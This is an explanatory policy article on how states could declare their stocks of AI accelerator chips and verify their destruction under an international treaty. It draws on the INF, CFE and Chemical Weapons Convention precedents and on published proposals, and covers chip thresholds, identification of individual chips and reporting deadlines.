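# Declaring national stocks of AI chips and verifying their destruction

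## What a chip declaration and destruction regime is, and who proposes one

An AI chip declaration and destruction regime is an arrangement by which states limit the hardware used for artificial intelligence. Each state submits a declaration, a formal list of the numbers, types and locations of its AI chips. Inspectors check the list against what they find, then watch the parties destroy an agreed part of the stock. No such regime exists for AI chips, but states have declared, inspected and destroyed missiles, tanks and nerve agents, and since 2023 a handful of researchers have worked out how much of that practice could apply to chips.

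### Why agreements on AI count chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes accelerators from the graphics processors in gaming computers by how fast they exchange data with one another. That speed lets hundreds or thousands of them work together on a single model for weeks or months. Because chips differ widely in computing power, many proposals measure stocks in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point. A chip with a quarter of an H100's computing power counts as 0.25.

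In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft uses computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities, because nobody can predict them with confidence before training.

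Chips are also practical to inspect. They are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so these companies do not control all production.

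Even an accurate count of chips has two weaknesses. First, as Shavit points out, the same hardware can train a beneficial model or a dangerous one, and the two jobs look alike from outside. A count therefore shows the most a state could do with its chips, but not what it is doing with them. Second, developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the requirement falls, a violator can use smaller and smaller facilities, until inspectors can no longer find them.

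Aarne and Petrie (2025) had already answered a version of this worry in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They reason that the same advances in training efficiency also help whoever has the most chips, so the best-equipped developers stay ahead and can use their lead to build countermeasures. An agreement would then only need to govern the most capable models at any given time. This reasoning is much less useful for a draft like MIRI's, which aims to keep anyone from reaching a particular level of capability. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

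### The problem of chips already in use

Future AI chips could be built to make verification easier. Shavit proposes giving each chip a permanent identity number and firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, so that an inspector could later determine what the chip had been training. Aarne and Petrie describe a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders or, in a stricter version, block forbidden jobs.

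A legacy accelerator is one made before an agreement takes effect, so it lacks the verification features the agreement requires. When a treaty enters into force, practically every accelerator in the world is a legacy accelerator. In 2023 Shavit put the number already sold at hundreds of thousands and warned that governments might be unable to retrofit many of them, or even to locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, now put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. Chips are easiest to track at the factory, and these have already left it, so most will come under control only if the states that hold them declare them.

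Governments then have a few options for existing chips. They could wait for newer chips to make the old ones matter less, but until then inspectors could not reliably catch training runs small enough to fit on the unmonitored stock. They could retrofit the chips with security features. Scher and colleagues think it might take two to five years to develop features that would stand up to a determined state, and then one to two years to retrofit the chips that authorities already track. Governments could also gather the chips into facilities where inspectors can watch them, or destroy them. Scher and colleagues regard gathering the chips as the only feasible course at present, short of destroying every existing stockpile.

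### From definition to destruction

All of these options except waiting start with a list of chips that other states have reason to trust. Verified destruction takes five steps: define, declare, check, search and destroy. An invented country, State A, illustrates what can go wrong in these steps. It has received 1,100,000 accelerators over the years and scrapped 40,000, so it has 1,060,000 left.

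The parties first define which chips the agreement covers. Arms control specialists call these treaty-limited items. The choice of unit matters because a limit on the number of chips would affect State A quite differently from a limit on computing power. State A will list 400,000 older chips worth 0.25 H100-equivalents each, while each of its other chips counts as 1.

State A then declares that it has 1,000,000 accelerators at 200 sites on a stated date. This number is the baseline against which inspectors measure every later change, and they visit the sites to check it. State A has secretly moved 10,000 of the declared chips away from one site, and inspectors who count the chips there may notice.

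Checking State A's list will not reveal the 60,000 accelerators it left off, so inspectors have to search for them. They can draw up a material balance, which compares what should exist with what the state has declared. State A received 1,100,000 accelerators, scrapped 40,000 and declared 1,000,000, which leaves 60,000 unexplained. The balance does not show where those chips are. To find them, other states would use their satellites and remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means, and could demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site they name as suspect.

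The last step is elimination, which means destroying a chip, or making it permanently unusable, by a procedure that inspectors can confirm. To confirm it, inspectors need an unbroken record of who held the chip and where, known as a chain of custody. Without one, State A could present scrap as the chips on its list.

### Three arms control precedents

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and on-site inspections continued until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew in August 2019, which ended the treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons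 for AI Treaties*, takes a fairly favourable view of the episode. The United States needed about five years from the start of the missile's development to make its accusation, but five years after that Russia had still deployed fewer than 100. Russia's development work also took place after the inspections had stopped.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited conventional weapons rather than banning them. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990, and it took effect in 1992. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. States had to destroy or convert anything above their share, and had done so with more than 50,000 items by the end of the reduction period in 1995. Russia suspended its participation in 2007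 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans a whole category of weapon for its 193 member states. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of that stock in July 2023 under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members also declared 97 production facilities and, according to Scher and colleagues, have verifiably destroyed most of them. The 72,000 tonnes include only what states chose to report. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to Syrian government forces.

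Missiles and tanks were government property, and an inspector could recognise one on sight. Most accelerators belong to companies and earn money every hour they run, and it is hard to tell their function from the outside. The CWC is the closest match of the three treaties because its inspectors also enter commercial chemical plants.

### What researchers have proposed

Four proposals describe in some detail how to count chips. They differ most in where the count comes from and what happens to the chips afterwards.

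| Proposal | Source of the count | Treatment of existing chips | Chips for destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Monitoring of chip factories | Those without security features remain a gap | None; owners report damaged chips |
| Baker | States' own reports, which inspectors verify | Confined to declared kinds of site | Chips that nobody will use again |
| Aarne and Petrie | Chip makers' records and any government registries | Registration, with some recalled for retrofitting | Failed devices that carry the new security hardware |
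| Scher and colleagues | States' own registers, with intelligence as a check | Consolidation in monitored facilities | Broken, surplus or otherwise decommissioned chips |

Shavit's "chip-owner directory" would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips fine enough for efficient training, so a consortium of governments could monitor their output and count the chips without relying on buyers' reports. The consortium would then follow each chip through packaging and sale, and if one went missing, its last holder would be responsible. The directory would list each chip's identity number with the name of its final owner, and inspectors would later ask to see a random sample of the chips. This method gives the strongest count of the four, but only for chips that leave the factory after monitoring begins.

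Under Baker's scheme, states would first notify an international organisation of the location, specifications and identity number of every cutting-edge AI chip, and do the same for the machines that make the chips. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Such a chip found anywhere else would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to establish what its owner intended to do with it. Baker intends the scheme to show that methods with a good record in nuclear arms control could also work for AI chips, and says explicitly that it is not a policy recommendation. Baker counts at least five separate layers of detection that could expose a state trying to use many chips in secret.

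Aarne and Petrie deal most directly with legacy accelerators. They propose a "census" of existing chips and expect it to reach very high coverage with little trouble, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the stock and export controls already require them to keep records. They would also set a low threshold for registration, because a registry is cheap to run and a government that already knows where the weaker chips are can tighten its oversight later if those chips turn out to be dangerous. They are less optimistic about governments, which could press companies to falsify records, and they doubt that anyone could conclusively prove that a state has no secret data centre.

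MIRI's draft would place the heaviest demands on states. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster above a small threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

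As the last column of the table suggests, none of the four would routinely require a state to destroy working chips. Scher and colleagues come closest, since they consider the idea but decline it. The argument for destruction is that it would slow breakout, a party's rapid return to prohibited activity with what it has kept or hidden. If existing chips were gone and factories had stopped making new ones, a violator would first have to build up chip production, which is slow and conspicuous. But destruction would also give up everything the chips could still do under supervision. Scher and colleagues judge that inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they do not think the longer breakout time clearly justifies that loss.

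That judgement depends entirely on the monitoring. If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off under continuous monitoring. Switched-off chips bring their owner no benefit, so destroying them would cost far less than destroying chips in use, and they remain available for a breakout. Two other provisions could take hardware away from a state. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the governing council could require a proven violator to give up AI hardware. A state that withdraws would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the other parties could act to ensure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

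The wider literature also covers declaration more fully than destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. The policy types that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate do not include destroying declared stocks, although they do envisage dismantling hidden facilities once found. A full declaration and destruction regime therefore has to combine several sources. Detailed proposals exist for the declaration, while the destruction of working chips comes from the arms control treaties and from an option that MIRI considered but left out of its draft.

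### Where governments stand in late 2026

Chip declarations do not appear to be part of the talks between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that within a week President Trump and President Xi had met in Washington, and the two sides had announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

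Bessent said on 10 November that the agenda was for the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported those remarks and added that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump went further and opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The only AI agreement Bessent announced was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).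 Eight days after his announcement, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Nothing in these reported agreements and agendas concerns declaring, counting or destroying chips. Government officials could still have raised the idea in private or in a forum that drew little coverage.

Governments that track AI accelerators do so for export control. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, looking for methods that the United States could put in place within about a year. They add that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. Under export checks, however, a government tracks the chips its companies have sold abroad but discloses nothing about chips in its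 own country.

The MIRI authors acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and their summary offers a gradual route to it. In the first stage, the United States and China would each track AI hardware within their own borders and share limited information. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and periodically disclose details of the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but the reported talks have not covered hardware disclosure, which would be the basis for a national declaration.

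## Deciding which chips count

Before State A can list its chips, the parties must agree which ones count. They have to choose a measure of computing power and a size below which owners need not report, and settle awkward cases such as gaming cards, broken chips and chips that a company keeps in another country. The same hardware could come to 1,000,000 accelerators under one plausible definition and 600,000 under another.

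### Measuring a chip

US export controls offer a definition that officials and chip makers already use. Entry 3A090 on the US control list covers AI chips and rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 15,824 TPP, so dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents.

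The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds as they stood in February 2025. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, about 0.3 H100-equivalents. The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough computing power per square millimetre of silicon, so a maker cannot avoid it by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A lower tier, which restricts sales to fewer countries, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more at a much lower density.

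Each of State A's older chips has a TPP of 3,956. A treaty that copied only the 4,800 threshold would exclude all 400,000 of them, which together provide 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Adding the lower tier would cover most or all of them, depending on their density.

Chip makers also design products to fall outside a definition. The first version of the American rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, basically the banned models with slower connections. A revision in 2023 banned those too. Aarne and Petrie think the revised definition covered the right chips, because buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. Raw computing power is safer to measure than connection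 speed, since a maker cannot reduce it without reducing what the customer is paying for.

Total processing performance (TPP) leaves out memory, which also limits how well a chip trains and runs large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) therefore requires both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second for a chip to be considered for sale to China. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than operations per second, but they also include a memory limit in their definition of a cluster.

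The effect of a percentage cut also depends on the unit. State A's declared stock is 1,000,000 chips but only 700,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty required it to halve the number of chips, it could scrap all 400,000 older ones and 100,000 newer ones, and lose just 29 per cent of its computing power. If the treaty required it to halve its computing power instead, it would have to scrap 250,000 newer chips even after scrapping all the older ones.

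The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* defined its five categories of equipment using both physical descriptions and lists of existing models. A battle tank, for instance, weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. An inspector with the lists needed only to recognise the model, and the parties could update the lists without amending the treaty.

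A chip treaty could do the same, with a list that gives each model's value in H100-equivalents and a TPP threshold for models not yet on it. New chips come out so often that being able to update the list quickly would matter more than it did for tanks. MIRI's draft gives some of this power to the head of its technical body, who could immediately change the size of a reportable cluster in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

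### The smallest holding that must be declared

MIRI's draft sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which a set of chips can cross on either computing power or memory. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a job together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the threshold.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips mainly to fit their limits on training. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that half of this, or 10¹⁵, goes into useful work. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second and take 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach 10²². Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

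| Chips working together | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 70,000 | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours | 165 days |
| 400,000 older chips at 0.25 each | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

The 70,000 chips in the table are the 60,000 that State A left off its list plus the 10,000 it moved, if those are newer models. Four hours is a best case, which assumes that State A has wired all the chips together and that they work as efficiently as a small group would, which large runs rarely achieve. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would pass MIRI's limit in under two days.

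The threshold also has to be enforceable and acceptable to citizens. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the threshold by keeping some old games consoles. Scher and colleagues expect a threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce, because small sites are much harder to find than large ones. They chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, but they say it might have to fall to eight.

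Other proposals forbid much less. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four limit training, and two of those, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. Those two would require a licence for machines of 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The smallest holding worth declaring depends on how much training a treaty forbids and how long negotiators want a violation to take. If they wanted a violator to need at least two years to reach 10²⁷ operations, they could ignore holdings of up to about 16,000 H100s, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

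### Why a fixed line weakens

Weak chips still add to the total. Sixty-four of State A's older chips make 16 H100-equivalents, and all 400,000 together would pass 10²⁴ operations sooner than the 70,000 newer chips that it hid or moved. The older chips need more electricity and more connections to do the same work, which makes them less valuable to their owners, but a government set on breaking the treaty might accept these drawbacks. Export controls do not solve this problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American rules rest on the assumption that somebody can stop restricted buyers from combining many lower-performance chips, but provide no means of doing it. A declaration should therefore include older models wherever an owner holds them in quantity.

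Better algorithms have the same effect as extra chips. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability, 16 chips can reach it in one year instead of two. After four such halvings, they need only 45 days. Scher and colleagues left some room for this by setting their limit below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate thresholds continually, and to loosen them if chips turn out less dangerous than feared.

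Developers are also learning to train across several sites. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centres (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). A rule that counts each building separately would understate the size of such a cluster. The American government has started to count linked buildings together. In November 2026 it introduced a licence requirement for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with a large amount of computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000 (about 758 H100-equivalents), which applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unified whole.

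Small sites with slow links are harder to deal with. State A could spread the 10,000 chips it moved over 625 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each, and no site would exceed MIRI's line. The draft forbids states to split clusters to avoid the rules, and it treats chips that work on one job as a single cluster wherever they are. To enforce either provision, however, inspectors would have to know that the 625 sites belonged together, and they could not learn that by counting the chips at any one site. Slow links would also delay State A. Aarne and Petrie think nobody is ever likely to train a very powerful model, by the standards of the day, across a large number of home computers. Racks of 16 data-centre chips are much better suited to the task than home computers, so this judgement is only partly reassuring here.

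### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards use much the same technology as AI accelerators, and the best of them could exceed a threshold meant for data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's leading gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI work than its leading data-centre chips, and are arguably better value.

Gaming cards would still be exempt. Large companies already avoid them for legal and practical reasons, despite their lower price. A state building a large cluster from gaming cards would have to buy so many that other governments would notice, and there may not be enough in the world anyway. Inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own, so restricting new sales would inconvenience gamers without doing much to stop criminals.

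Aarne and Petrie base this argument partly on a regime in which security hardware keeps the most powerful models out of reach. They think small amounts of computing in the wrong hands would then do little harm. That protection would not exist under a treaty covering mostly legacy accelerators. Their argument also concerns large clusters, while MIRI's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 53 cards with a TPP of 4,800 each.

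Buyers who cannot get the best chips turn to those the rules allow. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that China has had two ways to get Nvidia's computing power, buying cards that comply with American export rules and renting abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but they expect better hardware and training methods that need less communication to make those cards relevant.

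An exemption for consumer cards also needs a test for what counts as one. Entry 3A090 leaves out chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as the TPP is below 4,800. This test works reasonably well when the seller is a company that wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, but a state with its own chip industry could market its chips to gamers to get them exempted.

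MIRI's draft covers hardware that owners could adapt to AI, whatever its original purpose, and exempts ordinary people by the size of their holdings. A warehouse with thousands of gaming cards must be declared, but someone with one or ten has nothing to report. This seems the better rule because inspectors count cards instead of judging what the maker intended. It leaves a gap in monitoring sales, though. The draft asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so a buyer could build up a stock by buying weaker cards a few at a time.

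### Broken, spare and obsolete chips

Under MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise a state could report 10,000 working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, or repair faulty chips with parts from others. Spare chips also count, and chips in the same place form a cluster even if they are still in their boxes, so State A could not leave a storeroom off its list on the grounds that the chips there were not plugged in.

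The CFE Treaty did not count equipment that a state had taken out of service and was about to dispose of, items in museums, or items awaiting export. There is good reason for a chip treaty to be stricter, because a technician can carry an accelerator out of a building much more easily than someone could sneak a tank out of a scrapyard.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has special rules for "old chemical weapons". Article II defines these as weapons made before 1925, and weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated so far that they can no longer be used. States must declare them and let inspectors check the declaration, but they can then dispose of the pre-1925 ones as toxic waste instead of following the full procedure for a modern stockpile.

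Age alone would be a poor reason to treat chips leniently. Shells from the First World War have had a century to corrode, whereas a five-year-old accelerator may work as well as it did when new. The test of condition is easier to adapt to chips. A state could put chips into a category with lighter rules if inspectors confirmed that they no longer worked, and keep them there until they were destroyed.

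The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 180 days to report old weapons it finds after its first declaration. Farmers and builders in Belgium and France, for example, still dig up gas shells. A similar deadline would be useful for AI chips, because companies will surely come across forgotten accelerators in storerooms and closed offices. An honest owner could then report a find without confessing to a violation, and anyone who kept quiet after the deadline would have no excuse.

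### Whose chips a state must declare

A state may accept a definition of the hardware but argue that some owners are exempt. The Soviet Union did this with the CFE Treaty. Soon after the signing in November 1990, other governments learned that it had not declared about 5,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in Europe, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The equipment belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces and civil defence. Soviet leaders maintained that the treaty's limits did not apply to these units, although Article III counted all equipment in the treaty's five categories, with only a few exceptions.

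The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". *Over my dead body!*, an account of the dispute, takes its title from that remark. The Soviet Union submitted updated figures in February 1991 that still left out the disputed equipment, and the other signatories put ratification on hold.

The two sides settled in June 1991, about seven months after the treaty was signed. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow accepted ceilings for the disputed units as obligations outside the treaty. The ceilings for coastal defence and naval infantry were 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. These total 3,738 items, the same number Jamestown gives for the undeclared equipment in those two forces. Moscow also promised to cut its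 other holdings by the same amounts. According to an *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the arrangement worked because neither government had to give up its reading of Article III. The other parties got the reductions they wanted.

In a chip treaty, the likely candidates for exemption are armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have good reasons to keep their computers private. If the treaty exempted military computing, State A could transfer 60,000 accelerators to its defence ministry instead of hiding them. MIRI's draft applies to every cluster within a party's jurisdiction, whoever runs it. Negotiators would probably have to offer military sites some protection for their secrets during inspections, but that is a much smaller concession than exempting their chips from declaration.

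A state can also avoid limits by moving equipment outside the area they cover. Because the CFE limits stopped at the Urals, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals before signing. It answered complaints with a separate pledge, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by 1995. AI chips would be useful without being brought back, because their owner can operate them from another continent.

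A single installation can involve several countries. ByteDance, a Chinese company, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre through its Singapore subsidiary, a customer of the British provider Nscale (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). Norway would have to declare these chips if states list what is on their territory, and Britain would if states list what their companies run. China would not have to declare them under either rule.

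American export controls on such arrangements depend on where the parent company is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the November rule) may require a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence if it supplies enough computing to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Data centres therefore have to investigate who owns their customers.

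When one country has abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory without consent, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to declare them and admit the inspectors. The country that left them must pay for their destruction and provide the experts and equipment. Japan has been destroying munitions it left in China on these terms.

A chip treaty could divide the reporting in a similar way. The host state would declare the chips, because only its government can guarantee inspectors entry, and the treaty would count them only on the host's list. The owner's home state would report the same chips separately, giving inspectors two lists to compare. If the host had not joined the treaty, the home state's report would be the only one. For rented chips, the operator would also have to name its large customers and their parent companies. Otherwise, neither list would show ByteDance's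 use of the chips in Norway.

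## Drawing up the national declaration

Once the parties have agreed which chips must be declared, each government has to find out who owns them. Cloud companies, laboratories and universities hold most AI chips, and few governments have ever asked them for a list.

### Where the numbers come from

A national declaration starts with a law that requires owners to report their chips. Under the procedure Scher and colleagues describe, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents must report them to the domestic authorities, who share the reports with international inspectors. The United States passed a law of this kind in 1998 to bind its companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips domestically and consider only mandatory reporting very useful for clusters of every size.

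Reporting depends on owners being honest, so the authorities would compare the reports with sales records. They would request these records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, which buy chips and resell them in finished machines. Records from the past few years should identify most large buyers, but they are less helpful for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, which may have passed through several resellers. Inspectors can later use the same records to check whether the declaration is complete.

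Export-licence files are another source, though the exporting country holds them. A licence application names the chips' destination and the company that will use them. But the United States began to restrict AI chips only in October 2022, many sales to friendly countries need no licence, and chips that a state makes for itself have no export file. Smuggled chips are missing too. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The last buyer on record no longer has those chips, and whoever has them now may not want to explain where they came from.

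Payment may persuade some owners to declare their chips. A government could buy the chips outright, or let owners keep ownership if they move the chips to a monitored facility, perhaps by offering cheap electricity there. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody secretly repairs them. Scher and colleagues expect these programmes to work best for small clusters, where sales records are weakest. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, buying 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million. The United States government might owe compensation anyway, since the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use.

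### Identifying each chip

A declaration needs to identify each chip, because an owner could otherwise substitute one for another without changing the total. A data-centre accelerator is a processor and its memory in a single package, soldered to a circuit board, and a typical server holds eight of these boards. The maker gives each board a serial number. Many recent processors also contain a private key, a secret number that the maker sets in the silicon. To check the key, an inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector verifies the signature against the maker's records. The key is harder to copy than a printed serial label because it has to be extracted from the processor.

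*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protection of the private key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. A state might be able to obtain the key and make another device answer in the chip's place. A chip also needs power to answer, so an inspector can identify spares in a storeroom only by their labels.

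Repairs can make the register inaccurate even when the owner is honest. When a technician replaces a faulty board, the server keeps its number but contains a different chip. If a workshop moves a good processor from a damaged board to a sound one, the processor's key and the board's serial number no longer match the register. A dishonest owner could use the same technique to leave a broken processor on the registered board and use the working one on a board that no inspector has seen.

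The most robust rule would probably tie a chip's identity to the processor, which does the computing, and treat the board and server numbers as details that can change. Owners would log every repair and keep the removed parts until inspectors had seen them. For older models without keys, inspectors could attach tamper-evident seals when they first count the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals on this scale, with more than 23,000 in place at nuclear facilities.

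Repair workshops also belong on the list of sites. The INF Treaty's parties declared missile repair facilities as a separate category, and the CFE parties declared independent repair units. Chips would pass through repair in much larger numbers. If 3 per cent of State A's million declared chips failed each year, technicians would remove about 80 a day.

### The register and its deadlines

Article V of MIRI's draft requires each party's register to list, for every covered chip cluster, the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and the connections between them. The connections help to determine whether chips in separate places count as one cluster. Each party must submit its register within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and an updated one at least every 90 days after that.

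A party must also give at least 14 days' notice before it moves any chips, at home or abroad. The move cannot go ahead until the agreement's technical body approves it, and inspectors may watch. For an emergency move, the party reports as soon as it can and the technical body checks afterwards.

The earlier treaties set different deadlines:

| | First list | Regular updates | Movements and changes |
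|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | At signature | Every six months | Notice of missiles in transit |
| CFE Treaty | At signature, with 90 days for corrections | Every 15 December | Notice within five days if a unit's holdings in any category change by 10 per cent or more |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 days after the convention takes effect for a state | Yearly reports on destruction and on the chemical industry | 30 days' notice before the most dangerous agents go to another member |
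| MIRI's draft | 120 days after entry into force | Every 90 days | 14 days' notice and prior approval for every transfer |

The INF Treaty had the most detailed initial declaration. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) gave the two governments' holdings as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before they signed. It located each missile base to the second of latitude and longitude, with a site diagram attached. It listed 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common in England, and included a Dutch base, Woensdrecht, that had no missiles. Inspectors checked the data in 1988, and the parties revised it every six months, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

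Even so, the total changed after the first list. That list contained 2,619 missiles, 867 American and 1,752 Soviet, but the parties eventually eliminated 2,692. The difference was nearly 3 per cent, although the weapons belonged to two governments and stood on guarded bases. The same proportion of State A's list would be 28,000 chips. Inspectors should therefore expect an honest declaration to change and should ask the reason for each change.

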